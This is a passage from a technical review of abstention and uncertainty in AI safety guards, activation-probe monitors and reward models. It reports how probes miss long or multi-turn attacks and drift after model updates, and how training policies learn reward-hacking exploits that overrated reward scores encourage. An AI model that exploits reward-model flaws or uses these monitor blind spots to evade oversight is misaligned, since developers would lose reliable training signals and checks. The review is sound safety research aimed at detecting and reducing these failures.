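| Benchmark | Coverage, uncalibrated | F1 on accepted verdicts | Coverage, calibrated | F1 on accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
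| ATBench (agent logs) | 34% | 87.5% | 73% | 75.0% |
| PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a stated policy) | 42% | 79.9% | 78% | 67.2% |
| DynaBench (interactions with a stated policy) | 41% | 85.4% | 76% | 82.3% |

An operator who planned to review 20% of cases would have had to review 58% to 66% with the uncalibrated guard and 22% to 27% with the calibrated one. Pham and colleagues see this closer match to the plan as the main benefit of calibration, which it is for planning a review team. But the uncalibrated guard was much more accurate on the verdicts it kept. With no abstention, the two versions had almost the same F1 on each benchmark, between 65% and 75%. The uncalibrated guard became less confident on unfamiliar formats and abstained on the cases it was likely to get wrong, as a guard should. Since the two versions answered different shares of the cases, the results don't show which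 version's confidence scores better separate its errors from its correct verdicts.

The benchmarks changed the format and the rules. Pham and colleagues don't claim that their guard copes with entirely new areas of harm.

### Probes on long documents

For activation probes, the best evidence comes from Google's work on detecting requests for cyberattacks in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on longer ones, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These are some of the error rates, with a language model for comparison:

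| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
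| Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores across tokens. Suppose a request of 100 tokens scores 3 on each token, which gives a probability of harm of 95%. If the same request appears among 900,000 tokens of code that score −3 each, the average is almost exactly −3 and the probability is 5%. That score is as confident as the first, so a system that defers only scores near the middle would pass the document without further review.

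Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for a prompt of 900,000. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests averages scores over short windows and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less effect.

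The two-threshold system described earlier uses this design. It works well on long prompts because the researchers knew that length was a problem and chose a design that could handle it. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, with 1.3% of long attacks missed, but took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe still missed three times as many attacks in multi-turn conversations as in short prompts, although its training data included such conversations.

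### When the monitored model changes

A probe can also meet unfamiliar activations on perfectly familiar prompts, because developers keep updating the model that produces them. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model underneath with its next public version. They ran 18 such tests on 16 updates. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of the tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. These are the two largest changes, with detection meaning the share of harmful prompts flagged:

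| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% → under 0.1% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The AUROC barely moved because an update can shift all the scores together. Suppose harmless prompts' scores have a mean of 0 and harmful prompts' scores have a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of harmless prompts and 37% of harmful ones. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags 15% and 83%, and if the update subtracts 1.3, it flags 0.01% and 5%. The AUROC is 0.92 in all three cases. In the real updates, the spread of the scores changed too. The changes in both mean and spread predicted the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, while the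 change in mean alone did so in 73%.

An operator who checks only AUROC after an update would miss nearly all of this. It is better to run stored harmless prompts through the new model and see how their scores have moved. In Shire and Kim's tests across many layers, this kind of check caught 92% of the damaging changes, compared with 2% for an AUROC check, and gave a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones. The same prompts can be used to set a new threshold, which brought the false-positive rate back to within 4% of its target without new labels. A new threshold doesn't restore detection if the new model separates the two groups less well. For the Mistral update in the top row, detection with the new threshold was 35%, slightly below the original 40%.

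Eight of the ten increases came from a group of updates that mostly turned a base model into one that follows instructions. Among nine updates to models that mostly followed instructions already, six stayed within the limits. Operators who only replace one assistant with another may therefore see smaller shifts, but the two groups also used different prompt formats, which may explain the difference instead.

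Fine-tuning can also worsen a probe's ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), the AUROC of frozen probes fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, caused such a drop in only 1% to 3%. The 2,520 tests covered two models and four kinds of monitor. Large drops were most common for probes that detect private information (57% of tests) and least common for probes that detect whether the model should refuse (8%). Shire and Kim's probes may have held up better because they averaged over many tokens at the best layer, while Duan's used only the last token at six fixed layers.

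In a smaller set of tests, Duan repaired every damaged probe by learning a map from the new activations back to the old ones, again without labels. But Duan judged the repair by AUROC, which measures only ranking. When Shire and Kim tried maps of this kind, ranking stayed good, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold was often still off by a factor of more than 1.5. The operator should therefore set the threshold again after any such repair.

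### How much review a detector creates

Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are new in kind. A detector catches 80% of the new ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest:

- new messages rejected: 0.80 × 1,000 = 800
- familiar messages rejected: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950
- total sent to review: 50,750

Only 1.6% of the messages in the queue are new. Reviewing the whole queue at two minutes per message takes nearly 1,700 hours, and 200 new messages never reach it. The detector is still good. A random sample the size of the queue would contain only about 51 new messages, and the detector's AUROC is 0.96 if its scores for familiar and new messages follow bell curves of equal width.

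A stricter threshold makes the queue shorter and more useful but misses more. These are the figures for the same detector:

| Familiar messages rejected | New messages caught | Sent to review | Share of queue that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 50,750 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 56% | about 10,550 | 5.3% |
| 0.1% | 27% | about 1,270 | 21% |

Reviewers can also judge messages in groups. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor uses commercially. The system sets aside conversations that lie farther from the training data than 99% of the training examples do from one another, and groups similar ones. Reviewers then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise. If the 10,550 messages in the table fell into groups of about 50, reviewers would make about 210 decisions. A confirmed group, such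 as requests for help with running illegal gambling, becomes training data for the next version. But the guard has already let these conversations through, so the method closes gaps in the guard's coverage sooner without protecting the first users affected.

### Passing or blocking by default

If nobody can review the queue in time, the choice of default matters for messages that the guard labelled safe and the detector rejected. (If the guard labelled a message unsafe, passing it because it is also unfamiliar would throw away a warning.)

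Suppose the guard labelled all 50,750 rejected messages safe, but 20% of the new ones and 0.1% of the familiar ones are harmful. The queue then contains about 210 harmful messages and 50,540 harmless ones. With the costs used earlier, 20 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, the totals are:

- pass everything: 210 × 20 = 4,200
- review everything: 50,750 × 0.5 = 25,375
- block everything: 50,540

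Passing gives by far the lowest loss, which means the detector has no effect. Blocking gives a lower loss than passing only when a miss is more than about 240 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible for help with a biological weapon but not for a rude comment, so the same service may need different defaults for different harms.

At the strictest threshold in the table, reviewing becomes the option with the lowest cost. The queue contains about 1,270 messages, of which some 56 (4.4%) are harmful. Passing the whole queue costs about 1,110, blocking it 1,220 and reviewing it 640. At these costs, the detector is worth running only at a threshold that misses almost three quarters of the new messages. People who want to mislead a monitor can also choose familiar-looking inputs, which neither default affects.

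A monitor can also let the language model answer a doubtful prompt and then check the answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests this with Jev, the model described earlier that returns a choice and a confidence. A system with several thresholds and selective checks on answers refused 6.8 percentage points fewer of the harmless prompts than one that blocked every prompt with a risk score of at least 0.5, but it answered 3.2 points more of the harmful ones. If answering a harmful prompt is 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the system with checks is better as long as fewer than about 10% of prompts are harmful.

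The check on answers contributed little. It blocked 13 answers, only 7 of which were harmful. This reduced harmful prompts answered from 47 to 40 out of 720, and raised harmless prompts refused from 4 to 10 out of 250.

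## How well do reward models abstain, and what should training do then?

A reward model's mistake can change the behaviour of the language model it trains, whereas a monitor's mistake affects one request. If the reward model overrates answers that sound impressive but say little, training makes such answers more common. Researchers call this failure reward hacking or overoptimisation, and they call the language model being trained the policy. Reward models can identify many of the comparisons they are likely to get wrong. Using that information in training reduces reward hacking, but errors made with high confidence still affect the policy.

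### A single score has no confidence of its own

Preference training determines only the differences between scores, so even unlimited data would not determine the score of a single response. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, conclude that the uncertainty of a single score is ill-defined.

Two reward models can therefore give every answer different scores while having the same gap between the scores in each pair. Suppose one gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. The standard deviation of each answer's score across the two models is 7.1, but both models prefer A by one point. Taking the lower score for each answer as a precaution would mean always using the first model. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem with a training term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Xu and colleagues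 avoid single scores by using a model that reads both answers and returns the difference in score.

The difference between two reward scores gives a probability that one answer is better than the other, but this probability is misleading when the model overrates an answer. Suppose four answers score 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0, and the last is a bad answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The model assigns a probability of 88% to 90% that the bad answer is better than each of the others, but only 55% that the first answer is better than the second. A threshold of 80% would accept every comparison that the bad answer wins and reject the comparisons among the other three.

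### How optimisation selects overrated answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose all the answers are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winning score is then too high by about 1.0 with four answers and 3.0 with 512.

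In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used an open reward model to choose among answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% when the model chose from 512 answers per problem.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. According to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed this in 2023. They trained a policy on the scores of one reward model, the proxy, and used a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As training went on, the two models' scores diverged. A reward model therefore most needs reliable uncertainty estimates on high-scoring responses unlike most of its training data, and its average accuracy on a fixed test set is a weak guide to how it performs on those responses.

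### How researchers estimate reward uncertainty

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is with an ensemble. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points, then use the average of their outputs as the score and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Training and running full copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so many projects vary only a small part, such as the output layers on top of one frozen language model, or LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to its layers. Developers can also save compute by using dropout, which switches off random units on each run, and treating each run as a new ensemble member.

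A Bayesian last layer needs only one model. It computes the score as a weighted sum of features z, and its uncertainty is

u(z) = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and the rejected response in each training pair, and λ is a constant. Suppose one feature records whether an answer shows its working and another whether it concerns tax law. In 99 training pairs, the two responses differ by 1 in the first feature and never in the second, because both answer the same prompt. With λ = 1, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. An answer that shows its working has an uncertainty of 0.1, or 1.0 if it also concerns tax law. But when both answers in a pair concern tax law, the doubt about the subject cancels, and the uncertainty of the difference is only 0.1. Separate intervals around the two scores would make the comparison look much less certain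 than it is.

Some reward models also predict a variance for each score. This variance mainly reflects noise in the labels, such as disagreement between annotators. On unfamiliar responses, it may be as wrong as the score, since both come from the same network.

Xu and colleagues use a distance-aware method, the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). It limits how far the network can distort distances, similar to the repair for feature collapse described earlier. It then calculates an uncertainty u, which is at least 1 and grows as a pair's features move away from those of the training pairs. The model divides the reward difference between two responses by u, so a difference of 2 gives 88% confidence when u is 1 and 81% when u is 1.4. The division never changes which response the model prefers, and u is also the signal to abstain.

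### What RewardUQ found

*RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of 20 output heads, an ensemble of eight adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. It uses its test of non-overlapping intervals to judge confidence, and reports two rates. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons that are confident and correct, and the confident-false rate is the share that are confident and wrong. Their sum is the coverage. Suppose a reward model gets 800 of 1,000 comparisons right, and is confident about 400 of those and 40 of the 200 it gets wrong. Its confident-true rate is 40% and its confident-false rate is 4%, so its coverage is 44%. Its selective risk is 9%, because 40 of the 440 confident comparisons are wrong.

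The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs. Some runs started from general-purpose Qwen3 models, and others from Skywork models already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. No method performed best in every setting, and results depended most on the model's size and starting point.

The heads and the Bayesian layer, which can't change the features they receive, benefited most from starting with a Skywork model. The adapters and dropout did better when starting from plain Qwen3 models. Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, so its uncertainty estimates were probably worse than they needed to be. Gains diminished as models got larger. The confident-true rate rose faster than the confident-false rate fell, and the researchers attribute the slowdown to overconfidence.

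The ranking behind these conclusions does not measure abstention alone. With w as the share of comparisons the model gets right, the score is

confident-true / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − confident-false / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

The model in the example scores 0.365. If its intervals shrank to zero, it would be confident about everything and score 0.397. So a reward model that never abstains can outrank one that cuts its error rate from 20% to 9% by abstaining. *RewardUQ* also includes no reinforcement learning, so its results don't cover responses that a policy has learned to write to get a high score.

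### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble's disagreement reveals only the errors that its members do not share. Suppose the error of member k on a response is b + e_k, where b is common to all members and e_k is independent. Averaging K members divides the variance of the independent part by K but leaves b unchanged. The spread of the scores depends only on the e_k. If longer answers usually won in the training data, five members might give a long, empty answer scores of 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0. Their standard deviation is only 0.07, so the ensemble appears almost certain even though the scores are too high.

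*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models, both in reinforcement learning and for choosing among finished answers. Ensembles beat single reward models, and those whose members had different pre-training generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking remained because every member made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the biased average reward.

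An ensemble can detect an unfamiliar response only if its members extrapolate differently. Heads on one frozen model are especially limited, because feature collapse in that model affects all of them. Pre-training the members differently probably helps because it gives them different features, but it can't correct a bias in their shared preference data.

### What training can do with an uncertain score

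Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, generates several answers to a prompt and converts their scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Take the four scores from before, and suppose that the first three have an uncertainty of 0.1 and the last one 1.5. These are the advantages under different rules:

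| Rule | Score 1.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.9 | Score 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore uncertainty | −0.47 | −0.69 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Subtract the uncertainty | −0.24 | −0.88 | −0.56 | +1.69 |
| Subtract twice the uncertainty | +0.88 | +0.24 | +0.56 | −1.69 |
| Drop the uncertain answer | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 | – |
| Reweight by reliability | −0.80 | −1.18 | −0.99 | +0.32 |
| Ask a judge, which scores the last answer 0.5 | +1.07 | 0.00 | +0.53 | −1.60 |

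Without a correction for uncertainty, training discourages the three ordinary answers and strongly encourages the fourth, uncertain one. Subtracting the uncertainty halves the fourth answer's score, but its advantage hardly changes because the group's standard deviation shrinks too. Doubling the penalty makes the advantage negative. A developer who tunes the penalty on raw scores could easily miss this, because the advantage depends mostly on whether the uncertain answer still ranks above the others.

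Dropping the fourth answer restores a sensible order among the rest, but it puts no direct pressure on the policy to stop using the exploit if it already does. It also turns small score differences into large advantages. The three remaining scores differ by at most 0.2, and each has an uncertainty of 0.1, yet two of the advantages exceed 1 in absolute value.

The judge gives the most useful result here if it is right. If the fourth answer really deserved its 3.0, the judge could confirm the score and leave the answer's advantage at +1.73, whereas the larger penalty would discourage an excellent answer.

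### One formula for pessimistic rewards

Hahami and colleagues show that several common penalties are special cases of one formula. They treat the reward as a distribution, such as the scores of an ensemble, and replace it with

r̃ = −β log(average of exp(−r/β))

A small β gives low scores more weight. The formula approaches the lowest score in the ensemble as β approaches zero, and the mean score as β grows without limit. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula becomes the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − σ²/(2β), which is another rule already in use.

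Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members score a suspicious answer 3 and the other two score it 0, for an average of 2.4. The formula gives 1.43 with β = 1 and 0.40 with β = 0.25. The variance version gives 1.6 and −0.8, and the second value is below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because a few scores aren't enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a relative error of about 71% for five members.

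They also suggest setting β to the strength of the penalty that already keeps the policy close to its starting model, which would leave one less parameter to tune. In the group of four, β = 1 would reduce the uncertain score from 3.0 to 1.9, and β = 0.1 would reduce it to −8.3. The paper is theoretical and does not test which value works in training. No value of β can correct an error that all members share. If ten members all wrongly give 3, the reward is 3 at any β.

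### Reweighting with conformal intervals

The reweighting rule in the table comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, and a conformal procedure uses held-out ratings to decide how many of the gaps between them an interval must span. They treat wide intervals as noisy measurements. Let n_i be the noise variance of answer i, and s² the group's variance minus the average noise. The new advantage is

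Ã_i = s² / (s² + n_i) × (r_i − μ) / s

For the last answer in the table, the first factor is 0.10, which cuts its advantage from +1.73 to +0.32. But the formula still subtracts the ordinary group average μ, which the exploit has inflated, so all three normal answers keep their negative advantages.

The same thing happens in Pan and colleagues' example, where a user asks for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8, a rambling one scores 20, and the group average is 9. Reweighting shrinks the rambling answer's advantage but can't make the concise answer's advantage positive. Weighting the average by reliability would help. In the group of four, it would raise the best ordinary answer's advantage from −0.80 to +0.05.

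The intervals identify the more reliable scores. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the mean squared error was 0.387 on the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals, compared with 0.611 on a random half. The paper tests only the reward model and leaves online training to future work, although its abstract states that the method reduces reward hacking. The conformal guarantee also requires new responses to resemble the calibration data, and training moves the policy's responses away from that data.

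### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues tested routing both on fixed comparisons and in training. They trained a pairwise reward model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 comparisons and sent the pairs with the highest u to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers. As a control, they sent the same number of pairs at random. These are the accuracies in per cent on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which uses differences in style to make good responses harder to recognise:

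| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, uncertain pairs | RewardBench, random pairs | RM-Bench, uncertain pairs | RM-Bench, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| About 10% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| About 25% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| About 43% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

The system sent about 43% of pairs to the judge and got 86% of the judge's benefit on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench. This reduced judging time slightly less than it reduced calls, because the judge took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones.

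The effect on training was smaller. The researchers trained a policy on about 20,000 prompts with four answers each, using a method that needs only the differences between rewards. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without a judge. It was 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it decided a similar share chosen at random. Sending the judge a random 6% or 9% of pairs gave 26.5% and 27.7%, both lower than using no judge, so differences of one or two points may be partly noise. These benchmarks also use model judges, which may share some of DeepSeek-R1's preferences.

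### A novelty penalty for best-of-N selection

Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliar answers without asking whether the reward model is unsure about them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtract its prediction error from the reward:

r̃ = r − λ × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

The small network should predict well on answers like those it has seen and badly on others. Its training needs no human labels, only prompts and the policy's own answers. The researchers trained it on GSM8K and tested it there, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

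| Test | Reward alone | Penalty alone | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty helped in every test, including the two that differed from its training data. On those two, however, the penalty alone beat the combination of the penalty and the reward model's scores. The reward model was so unreliable there that choosing the most typical answer worked better than using its scores. That would be a good reason for the reward model to abstain on the whole task.

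Part of the penalty's benefit may come from detecting unusual formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer lacked the required final line, which typical answers include. A wrong answer in the usual format would be harder to detect, and a correct answer could lose reward for using an unusual method.

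The network also works less well if it predicts too accurately. Larger versions had about half the prediction error of the small ones but gave lower accuracy at N = 512, apparently because they predicted the features of unusual answers too. Predicting random features instead of the reward model's own reduced accuracy at N = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9% with λ = 0.8.

### Distance and likelihood on reward models

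Researchers have also applied open-set scores to reward models. An early example, the energy score, succeeded on garbled summaries, but reward hacking produces fluent text. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested a Mahalanobis distance on responses from trained policies. The method trains the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then measures how far each response lies from those the policy gave before reinforcement learning. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were clear outliers, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to the original ones.

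The distance can serve as a warning as well as a penalty. If the original responses follow a bell curve in this space, developers can set a threshold that flags 1% of them. If it flags a much higher share of the policy's new responses, that suggests reward hacking, and the developers can stop training early. But the method depends on the quality of its features and labels. In this test, an exploit that GPT-4 also considered a good answer would have counted as normal.

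Likelihood already plays a part in most reward-based training through the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting model. For each response y, it charges

β × (log p_policy(y) − log p_start(y))

This penalty uses a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much the policy has changed, not how different the response is from the reward model's training data. If training makes an exploit 20 times as likely, the penalty is only 3.0β, even if the reward model's data contained nothing like it. Miao and colleagues object that this penalty also restricts harmless changes in wording, so they penalise distance in the reward model's features instead.

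### When the judge is wrong or unsure

A stronger judge has its own weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time on the hardest part of RM-Bench. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions it scored 95.5%, slightly below the small reward model's 95.8%. Routing 43% of those pairs to the judge raised the score to 98.3%. Xu and colleagues nevertheless treat the judge's preferences as almost certain. If they gave each preference a probability of 99%, it would count as a reward difference of 4.6, so one wrong verdict could outweigh many small differences between ordinary answers.

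Judges may also become less accurate as the policy improves. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the judge and the training method. These figures may not apply to DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't fine-tuned as a judge, but developers who replace it with a cheaper, fine-tuned model may see a similar drop.

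One answer is to let the judge abstain too. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) do this for judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The judge first relies on its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and tries again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains. The researchers choose both thresholds on labelled data with a binomial bound like the one described earlier.

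Searching greatly increased coverage. One judge's coverage on a set of real search queries rose from 7% to 82% at a target error rate of 20%. Average error rates stayed at or below the target in every setting, even when the researchers repeated the searches three months later and got many different pages. But the main results do not strictly guarantee the target error rate, because they do not correct for trying many pairs of thresholds.

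A stricter target shows how often such judges would have to abstain. This is the highest coverage that any of the four judges reached with a target error rate of 10%:

| Answers written by | TriviaQA | PopQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 89% | 20% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46% | 7% | 10% | 11% |

Coverage was much lower on answers from the larger model. If the same holds during training, a judge would abstain more often as the policy improved. These tests covered only facts that a search can check, and judging which of two essays is better may be harder.

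Comparisons that neither model can settle could still improve the reward model. Xu and colleagues suggest having human annotators label the most uncertain pairs and adding those labels to the training data. Singh and colleagues' results support regular updates, since judges trained on newer models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate at judging those answers than judges trained on older models' answers. Developers would also need to label some randomly chosen confident comparisons, because an error shared by the whole ensemble would never appear among the uncertain ones.
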